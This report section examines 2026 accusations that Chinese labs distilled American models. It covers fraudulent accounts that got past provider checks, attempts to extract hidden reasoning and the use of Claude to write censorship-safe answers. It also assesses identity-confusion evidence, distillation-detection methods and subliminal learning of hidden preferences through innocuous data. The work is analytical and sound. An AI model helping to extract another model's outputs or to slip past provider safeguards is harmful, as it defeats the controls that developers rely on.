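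In April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models but could not reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

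In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They judge that the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

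Anthropic published another report that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi, and called Alibaba's campaign the largest, according to WDEZ, an American radio station's news site. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that the company keeps from users. The attempt ran through July and involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded or how many of the users were linked to Moonshot.

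### How much of this outsiders can check

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures come from their own records, which they have not released, so outsiders can't check the internet addresses or the link between an account and an employee. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. OpenAI is also not sure that all the operators it saw were a single actor.

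One claim in the advisory conflicts with public release dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later. They include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong end date. As written, though, the list can't be right for the original R1, because DeepSeek could have used few of the listed models other than GPT-4 and GPT-4o to train it.

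The agencies' agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the agencies may be partly repeating what the companies told them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, and OpenAI passes findings to the government.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, which often charge less. Anthropic has long supported American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues in the February post that distillation strengthens the case for them because the laboratories need such chips to distil on a large scale. Kratsios's memorandum appeared while President Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing to seek economic concessions, as Axios reports in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These interests do not make the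 accusations false, and the accusing companies also had some reason to keep quiet, since they were admitting that thousands of false accounts had got past their checks.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the accusers. A paper by eight researchers from seven institutions suggests that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models, and it also implicates Z.AI's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The best evidence comes from Chinese developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries the review, which gives several examples:

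- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
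- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, to help train a smaller model to do the same.

These papers confirm premise 4 for particular models. Alibaba's researchers trained smaller models in the company's line, and the university researchers retrained a model that another organisation had released. The papers don't show that the flagship models of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot depend on American output in the same way.

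### The replies from China

Chinese officials do not deny that their companies distil. NDTV reports, from a US official's account, that when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. China's commerce ministry has also called distillation a neutral technique that the whole industry uses.

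The ministry has a good case on the technique. Distillation isn't illegal, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it to develop its open model Olmo 3, according to CNAS. The complaint is that the Chinese companies lied about who they were to get OpenAI's and Anthropic's output, and broke terms that restrict using it to build competing models.

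American firms also build on Chinese models, many of which anyone may download and modify. These firms start from the Chinese model itself rather than from its collected answers, usually with its developer's permission. This could also make models from the two countries resemble each other, with any values passing from the Chinese model to the American one.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. The agencies later said that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The denial and the accusation may not fully contradict each other, since a company could train on some output from American models at one stage and still honestly say that distillation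 did not create the model.

The accused companies don't represent the whole industry. ByteDance, TikTok's owner and a major model developer, has reportedly forbidden its laboratory to distil outside models and is not among the six companies in the advisory.

Beijing's policy covers more kinds of distillation than the American complaint does. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way of making small, cheap models for industry. Reuters found no government document that instructed companies to distil American models. One of Reuters' sources said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

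The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even if Washington is right, distillation may not explain why the models' values are similar. A developer might catch up in mathematics entirely through distillation, while its model's values come from another source.

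### Mostly skills, with some exceptions

Most of the distillation that the accusers describe targeted technical skills, which have little to do with opinions. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted the abilities that set Claude apart from other models, which were reasoning, tool use and coding. According to the agencies, Moonshot targeted software engineering and mathematics, StepFun targeted coding and agentic functions, and MiniMax targeted reasoning and software engineering. Help Net Security reports in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) that Z.AI distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning. A worked solution to a programming problem contains no view on moral questions such as euthanasia, although it may carry some of the teacher model's tone.

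Some items on the agencies' lists are more closely related to values. The agencies say that DeepSeek sought "coach/assistant capabilities", creative writing and better answers to questions, and that Alibaba sought dialogue for customer service. A coach's advice on whether to leave a secure job, for example, depends on how the coach weighs security against ambition. The agencies do not describe the material further, so it is unknown how much of it concerned personal decisions.

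Grading is hard to classify. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, and that the tasks involved rubrics. If DeepSeek wrote the rubrics, Claude's own outlook could affect the scores only through how it interpreted them. Claude would have more influence if it also wrote the criteria, or if they were as vague as "is this reply helpful?". Anthropic doesn't say what kinds of replies Claude graded.

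Only one of the alleged targets directly concerns political opinion, and it counts against the inheritance explanation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and infers that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to make its own models comply with Chinese rules. Distillation trains the student on whatever the developer prompts the teacher to write, which may differ from the teacher's default answers.

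Another case could involve a much wider range of subjects. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Customers ask about many subjects, so if Moonshot trained on the replies, it trained on any advice Claude gave about family and health as well as code. If Moonshot passed Claude's replies back to its customers, a researcher who surveyed Kimi through the company's service in those ten days might have recorded some of Claude's answers as Kimi's.

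### Small beside pretraining, large beside post-training

Anthropic counts exchanges, so comparing its figures with the size of a training set requires an assumption about their length. This report assumes that an average exchange yields 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" implies the same order of magnitude. For all three companies, the report uses the size of DeepSeek-R1's pretraining data, 14.8 trillion tokens, as typical.

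| Company | Tokens from Claude, at 2,000 per exchange | Share of 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 26 billion | 0.18% |

Exchanges with coding agents may be much longer, but even at ten times the length, DeepSeek's share would be only 0.02 percent. Chatbot text picked up from the web could easily be a larger share. If chatbots wrote just 1 percent of the pretraining text, which is a guess, that would be 148 billion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude. The answers that developers collected on purpose are probably a tiny proportion of all the text these models were trained on.

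These exchanges can matter far more in post-training, which uses much less data. If a developer post-trained on a million example answers and kept one in five of the exchanges it collected, DeepSeek's exchanges would supply 30,000 examples, or 3 percent of the set, and Moonshot's would supply 680,000, or more than two-thirds. No company has published the real numbers for either assumption. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used only 10,750 examples to retrain a model with 72 billion parameters.

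Distillation aimed at skills could still affect values. If only 1 percent of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges touched on a personal or moral question, that would be 34,000 exchanges, three times the size of the Shanghai set. That many exchanges might not change a student model's values, however, and Anthropic expects distilled models to lose its safeguards.

The true amounts could be smaller than Anthropic's figures suggest, for two reasons. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, so at 50 exchanges per task MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks. The agencies also say that MiniMax's engineers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for their own software work. If Anthropic's count includes that work, some of the traffic was ordinary use of the product, although a company could also save the results and train on them. The true amounts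 could also be larger, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns that it detected against Claude.

### The dates do not fit the surveys well

The alleged copying could help explain the American lean only in models released after it began. The ten Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The agencies say that DeepSeek began copying by late 2024, Moonshot by mid-2025, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun in late 2025 or after, and Z.AI by mid-2026. On these dates, the copying could have affected at most four of the models tested, two from DeepSeek and two Kimi models from Moonshot. One of those, DeepSeek-V2, came out in May 2024, months before the earliest date in the advisory.

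The agencies' dates may be too late, since they say "at least" about DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Alibaba's own researchers were training on GPT-4's output by April 2025. The companies behind the Ernie, Baichuan and Yi models are harder to account for, because the agencies accuse none of them, yet their models also lean towards Americans on the moral surveys. Public ChatGPT conversations and model-written web pages could have reached every company on the list, including these three. Using these sources leaves no record with OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody has measured how much of either went into the models.

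## What it shows when a model says it is ChatGPT

Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the accusations of distillation, but they can ask a chatbot who made it. Several Chinese models have replied that they are ChatGPT or that OpenAI developed them, and many people have taken this as proof of copying. Researchers use the term "identity confusion" for a model naming another model or developer when asked what it is. How much such a reply proves depends on where the model's answer comes from.

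### Why a model has no inside knowledge of its maker

A model can't look up its own origins, so it answers "Who made you?" as it answers anything else, with words that its training has made probable. Suppose a developer's web data contains 1,000 passages in which a chatbot introduces itself. OpenAI is named in 700, other companies in 298, and the developer in only 2, because its model did not exist when the crawler collected most of the pages. A base model that learned from these passages would name OpenAI about 70 percent of the time and its real maker almost never.

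Developers can teach a model its correct name in post-training by adding example conversations in which the assistant gives that name. They can also put the name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation in the company's own app. Someone who questions the model through an API may not have those instructions and may get a different answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes identity confusion mainly to poor post-training, which leaves the model to fall back on patterns from pretraining.

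Even good training teaches a model only roughly what it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their APIs. In 314 of 320 trials the models gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, but none gave its exact model name. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason step by step before answering, did not clearly recognize their identities.

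The training also works better in some languages than in others. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, from a company that resells access to many developers' models, gives the share of answers in which a model named itself correctly in each of ten languages:

| Model | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 67% in Chinese | 100% in German |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 66% in English | 100% in Korean |
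| GLM-5.1 (Z.AI) | 26% in Korean | 95% in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% in Japanese | 47% in Chinese |

The remaining answers don't necessarily name another company, since a model can also answer vaguely. But each model has only one training history, so a share that varies from 26 to 95 percent can't be a direct measure of that history.

### Spark, Seed and DeepSeek-V3

One of the first public cases was Spark, a model from iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. According to Li and colleagues, Spark appeared in one exchange to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer, and when a user asked about its API, it linked to OpenAI's developer site. People suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said the link came from training data that many companies use. ByteDance's Seed also identified itself as GPT.

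The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Simon Willison reports in *DeepSeek v3* that when he asked the model what it was, it claimed to be based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture. When he then asked which DeepSeek model it was, it answered that it was DeepSeek-V3, created exclusively by DeepSeek. The second question already named DeepSeek, so it tested very little.

Other people tried to measure how often DeepSeek V3 said it was ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reports that the AI researcher Lucas Beyer got that answer five times out of eight. Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost* quotes Samuel Müller, who got it in about one trial in five and thought the question had to begin with a lower-case letter. If the true rate were one in five, the chance of five or more out of eight would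 be only about 1 percent, so the wording or settings probably made a difference. If the answer depends on the case of one letter, it is a poor measure of how much ChatGPT text a model has learned from.

In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, a columnist called the model's claim "all the proof I need". Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, thought the model had clearly received ChatGPT's answers at some point, but that nobody could tell from where and it might have been an accident (ITC.ua, 2024). DeepSeek later admitted that its base model had learned from web pages containing such answers, which fits an accident but doesn't rule out deliberate training on them.

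### The same mistake in American models

Li and colleagues report that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin (Ernie in English), a model line from its Chinese rival Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, said that Baidu had developed it and that Google had not, and maintained this when the user switched to English. GPT-4, questioned through the API, called itself GPT-3 once and GPT-3.5 another time.

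Pretraining data explains these answers well. Many of the chatbots that introduce themselves on the Chinese-language web are Chinese, so a model that has seen too few Chinese examples of its own name will tend to give the name of one of those chatbots. Gemini could therefore call itself Baidu's model even if Google had not distilled that model. GPT-4 learned mostly from text written before it existed, when OpenAI's best-known models were GPT-3 and its successors.

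The mistakes have continued in newer models. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post, tested 102 models and found that 36 named a different model on at least one prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. Asked in Chinese, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Kilo, which sells access to coding models, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has sometimes called itself Qwen in Chinese and that nobody outside Anthropic knows why. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) audited 41 commercial models and found that 11, including some from American and European companies, named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

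Given these cases, a model's claim to be ChatGPT can't be treated as proof that it was distilled from ChatGPT. If DeepSeek-V3's claim to be ChatGPT proved that DeepSeek distilled ChatGPT, then Claude's claim to be DeepSeek would prove that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. Both could be true, but training on Chinese web text is a simpler explanation for Claude's claim, and web text could similarly explain DeepSeek-V3's. It is still informative to look at which developers models name by mistake. *STEMMA* (2026) tested whether models keep to a consistent identity, and most of those that misnamed their developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This is what one would expect if American models' output has spread furthest, whether through the open web or deliberate collection.

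### Seven confused models out of 27

Li and colleagues made the first systematic study of language models' confusion about their own identity. They tested 27 models, 17 of them Chinese, with 77 questions about a model's identity, developer, abilities and relationships with other companies. They asked some of the questions in the language less familiar to the developer, Chinese for American models and English for Chinese ones. Another language model compared the answers with the developers' own documentation. Seven of the 27 models, or 26 percent, gave at least one confused answer. In 63 percent of the cases of confusion, the model named the wrong creator.

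The researchers stopped questioning a model as soon as it made one mistake, so the 26 percent is the share of models that made at least one mistake, not how often they made them. Their sample also includes three versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Spark, whose answers had caused the controversy, now gave the right name every time. iFlytek had evidently taught the model its name, but that doesn't show whether the original suspicion was justified.

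The researchers then tried to find the cause by comparing outputs. They gave the models questions from HC3, a public dataset that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and counted how often each part of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) appeared in the replies. Each model became a list of frequencies, and the difference between two models p and q was the ordinary straight-line distance:

distance = √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²)

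Versions of the same model were close together. Two sizes of GPT-2, for example, were only 0.9 apart. Some models from different companies also looked close, including DeepSeek and Yi-34B, but the likeness weakened when the researchers repeated the test on other parts of the dataset. The confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the confusion comes from hallucination, in which a model makes up a false answer, rather than from one company reusing another's model.

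The comparison does show that Spark wasn't ChatGPT with a new name, because its replies would then have had ChatGPT's mix of nouns and verbs. Spark could still have been trained on some of another model's text, since a student model that learns from a teacher for part of its training keeps most of its own patterns. Suppose 25 percent of ChatGPT's words are nouns and 15 percent are verbs, and a Chinese model's figures go from 30 and 12 to 29 and 12.6 when its developer trains it on ChatGPT answers. The distance between the two models falls by a fifth, from 5.8 to 4.7, but an outsider who sees only the finished model will measure 4.7 and conclude that the models are distinct.

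The study also assumed that developers act in good faith, which leaves little room for deliberate copying as an explanation. And "hallucination" doesn't account for why the made-up name is so often OpenAI's. A model that invented its maker at random would sometimes name IBM or Samsung. Models usually name OpenAI, which suggests that the name comes from training text, but the distances can't show how that text got there.

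### Likeness to GPT-4o, and base models that name the wrong maker

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues, mostly from Chinese institutions, used two tests to try to measure distillation itself. In the first, they asked eight models about their developers, partners and location, using prompts designed to make a model depart from the description of itself it was trained to give. An automatic procedure varied the prompts and kept those that worked. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and people who checked samples of its judgements mostly agreed with them.

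GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another model, or another company's product, in 25 percent of attempts, and R1 did so in 29 percent. Some of the prompts contained names or role-play that could have prompted these answers. Counting only answers to prompts without such names lowered DeepSeek-V3's score to 7 percent and R1's to 5 percent.

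The scoring is also biased. The judge's instructions list claims to be ChatGPT or Claude, or a product of OpenAI or Anthropic, as false identities. A Google model that claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin would not fit any item on the list, so the test finds traces of two American companies but would probably miss traces of a Chinese one.

The more revealing comparison is between base models and the versions that had gone through post-training. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a false identity:

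| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8 | 8.2 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an American base model, has the highest figure. Base models have had no training on example answers, so web contamination is the obvious explanation for most of these claims, and Lee and colleagues suggest it for Qwen2.5 7B. But they also conclude that base models are more heavily distilled than instructed ones, which doesn't follow. A developer makes the instructed model by training the base model further, so the instructed model starts with everything the base model learned from ChatGPT text. Post-training then teaches it to give another name. If the example answers in post-training came from GPT-4o with the names changed, the instructed model would be more heavily distilled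 than its base and would still score zero.

In the second test, twelve models answered three sets of questions: difficult general requests, mathematics problems, and prompts from ShareGPT. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how closely it resembled GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and detail.

| Model | Likeness to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |
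| Qwen-Max | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Doubao | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max are almost as similar to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o is. Doubao, also Chinese, is among the least similar, so being built in China does not by itself produce the likeness. To check the measure, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers. Its score on the general requests rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, but part of the rise may be memorisation because they used the same questions for training and testing.

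Phi-4 is the best check on both tests, because Microsoft openly trained it on GPT output. It should come first on both but does on neither. On the identity test it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, which the researchers did not count as false. They infer that Microsoft had carefully selected the data about the model's identity. Phi-4 scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3 on similarity to GPT-4o. On the mathematics problems alone, both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B were more similar to GPT-4o than an earlier version of GPT-4o was. Good solutions to the same equation tend to look alike, so similarity on these problems can come from competence as well as copying.

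The most specific evidence comes from Qwen-Max. The open Qwen2.5 models mainly named GPT, but 32 percent of the samples behind Qwen-Max's identity score referred to Claude. In several examples the model first refused to play the role set by the prompt, then introduced itself as Claude, in wording close to Claude's own refusals. Lee and colleagues conclude that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. The wording of a few refusals does not fully support that conclusion, but a model is less likely to pick up a whole pattern of response by accident than a famous name. This version of Qwen-Max dates from September 2024, about a year before the earliest date on which the American agencies say Alibaba was copying.

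Lee and colleagues also tested whether the false names are simply hallucinated. Some models had made up a product called PersonGPT, so the researchers asked every model who had developed it. GPT, Gemini and Llama invented an answer, while the others, including the three models with the most suspicious identities, did not. The test used only one question, but the result is some evidence against hallucination as a complete explanation.

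### Looking for the teacher in the text

A developer can change the name a model gives itself with a few examples, so recent methods analyze its writing instead. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained a system to recognise which family of models had written a text. The system attributed two models distilled from GPT to the GPT family, although one started as a Qwen model and the other as a Llama model, because GPT's writing habits had outweighed those of the original models. If a model's history is unknown, the same result shows only which family its writing most resembles.

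Other methods have a similar weakness or need information that auditors rarely have. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that assigns every answer to one of a list of candidate teachers and has no built-in way to reject them all. Companies can also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their models' output, but it can't help trace text that competitors collected before the watermark was added.

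Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they measure the loss, which is how improbable a model finds the teacher's text on average, and compute

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

The teacher with the highest score is the likeliest source of whatever the model learned between the two versions. Suppose the losses are as follows:

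| Candidate | Earlier version | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Teacher B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The later version assigns a higher probability to B's text than to A's, but so did the earlier version, perhaps because B writes simple sentences. Training moved the model towards A. Measuring against the earlier version solves the problem in Li and colleagues' comparison, which had none.

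Rawat and colleagues trained small models on the output of three teachers, kept the 19 students that improved, and tested whether the method could identify each student's teacher from four candidates. It did so almost every time. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from R1.

Deciding whether a model had any of the candidates as a teacher is harder. The researchers set a threshold that a score had to pass, then tested the method with the true teacher on the list and with it removed. The table shows how often the yes-or-no answer was right:

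| True teacher | Threshold set with this teacher's other students | Threshold set without this teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 24 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Total | 63 of 76 | 46 of 76 |

Accuracy drops from 83 percent to 61 percent when the teacher is new to the method. Guessing would be right half the time. An auditor could avoid the drop by first training a few students on each suspected teacher. Llama is hard to identify either way, which the researchers attribute to a weaker signal because it doesn't reason step by step.

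The method has two more limits that matter for the accusations against Chinese companies. When it had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it never identified R1 as the teacher. OpenAI hides the reasoning of its reasoning models, so outsiders lack the text the method needs. The method also requires the probabilities that the student assigns to a text, which a company that publishes only a chatbot does not provide.

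Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, applied the method to models with undisclosed histories. With an early DeepSeek model as the reference, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. For Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, R1 ranked first by a wide margin. The researchers call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. If the QwQ-32B result is right, one Chinese company distilled another's model, and any American habits in R1 could have reached Alibaba's model that way.

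### A worked example

A claim to be ChatGPT can be evidence of distillation without being proof, and the strength of the evidence depends on a comparison. The numbers here are invented. Before anyone questions a certain model, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that its developer distilled ChatGPT heavily, and a 50 percent chance that ChatGPT text reached the model only through web contamination. A heavily distilled model claims to be ChatGPT 60 percent of the time, and a model with web contamination alone does so 30 percent of the time. If the model makes the claim, the chance of heavy distillation is

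(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 67 percent

So the claim raises the chance from 50 to 67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Chance of heavy distillation after the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Chance before the claim is 20% | 33% |
| Contamination alone produces the claim 50% of the time | 55% |
| Contamination alone produces the claim 5% of the time | 92% |
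| Both kinds of model make the claim 5% of the time | 50% |

The rate at which contamination alone leads models to say they are ChatGPT matters most, and nobody has measured it. If it were low, the claim would be close to proof of distillation. Lee and colleagues' base models suggest that it isn't low, at least before post-training, and so do Google's models that named Baidu. The last row assumes that every developer teaches its models their names. The claim would then be rare, and it would show that the developer had been careless but would not be evidence of distillation.

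Repeating the question adds little. Five of Beyer's eight answers claimed to be ChatGPT, but all eight came from one model with one history, so the five claims are not separate pieces of evidence. They help distinguish heavy distillation from contamination only if heavily distilled models make the claim more often than contaminated ones do, and nobody knows how much more often. A model that never claims to be ChatGPT may still be heavily distilled, since under the original assumptions the absence of the claim lowers that probability only from 50 to 36 percent.

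Before weighing a model's claim to be ChatGPT, readers need other evidence, such as developers' papers and companies' records, to estimate how likely it is that the model was trained by distillation. The claim adds little for someone who already finds Anthropic's report of fraudulent accounts convincing, and it isn't enough to settle the matter for someone who doubts that report.

### From a name to an amount, and from an amount to values

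A model that says it is ChatGPT has almost certainly trained on text that ChatGPT wrote or that people wrote about ChatGPT, but the amount could be almost anything. Rawat and colleagues, using a far more sensitive method, identified a teacher model after a student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers. A trace that appears after 32 examples can't show whether a developer collected 32 or three million.

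A model's claim to be ChatGPT is an even poorer guide to its values, because a model can learn a name and a moral outlook from different texts. It could pick up OpenAI's name from stray remarks in ChatGPT's algebra solutions without picking up any view on divorce. A developer might also collect a million ChatGPT replies about marriages and family quarrels and replace "OpenAI" with its own name throughout. The resulting model would not say it was ChatGPT, although it had learned from the kind of text that could convey ChatGPT's outlook.

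Qwen-Max's imitation of Claude comes closest to linking a model's claimed identity to its values, because the model used Claude's name and also refused requests the way Claude does. But Lee and colleagues measured how it responded to attempts to make it play a role. They did not ask it whether divorce or euthanasia is ever justifiable.

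## Whether distillation passes on a teacher's values

Most of the answers that American companies accuse Chinese developers of collecting are about code, mathematics and reasoning. According to Premise 5, a student model that trains on such answers learns the teacher's values along with its skills. Nobody outside the companies can test this on Kimi or DeepSeek, but researchers can test it on small open models, where they can choose the teacher's values and control every example the student learns from.

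Distillation plausibly passes on a teacher's values when the teacher's answers express opinions. A student that learns from thousands of replies sympathetic to divorce will probably become more sympathetic to divorce, much as Llama 2 became more favourable to Beijing after it trained on Chinese state media. It is harder to accept that a student would pick up its teacher's values from algebra solutions.

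### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that never mentions them. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. In one version, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Some students trained on the numbers alone came to name the cat as their favourite animal, and even made cat puns.

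Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. But it occurs mostly when the teacher and student start from the same base model.

A simplified example shows why a shared base model would matter. Telling a model to love cats slightly changes its probabilities for every kind of text, including text unrelated to cats. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "982" after "845, 778" from 4 to 5 percent. This link between cats and 982 is an accident of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that pretraining sets. A student with the same weights has the same link, so an adjustment that makes 982 more likely will tend to make cats more likely too. A model with different weights may not have this link.

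American teachers and Chinese students don't usually share a base model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot pretrain their own, and Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. If technical data could pass on values only through subliminal learning, training a Kimi model on a million of Claude's programming answers would not change its answers to questions about divorce. Subliminal learning would matter more when a company uses one version of its own model to train another.

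### Training a model on a known mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether opinions pass from teacher to student, using student models from the teacher's company and from others. To make teachers with known opinions, they took questions from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

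They reworded half of these questions 25 times each and used them to train three base models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's majority answer as the target rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The remaining examples had the second group's answer as the target.

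To measure the result, they counted the questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer (n₁) and those on which it gave the second group's (n₂), and computed

agreement score = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and matches the Democratic majority on 72, the Republican majority on 24 and neither on 4. Its score is 72 / 96 = 0.75, where 0.5 would mean that it matches each party equally often. If 60 percent of its training examples had Democratic answers, its score exceeds that share by 0.15, and Liu and colleagues call this excess amplification.

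Some actual scores for Llama after training on example answers, on the questions that the training covered, are:

| First group | First group's share of the training answers | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 0.72 |
| Democrats | 40% | 0.26 |
| College graduates | 80% | 0.97 |
| College graduates | 40% | 0.23 |
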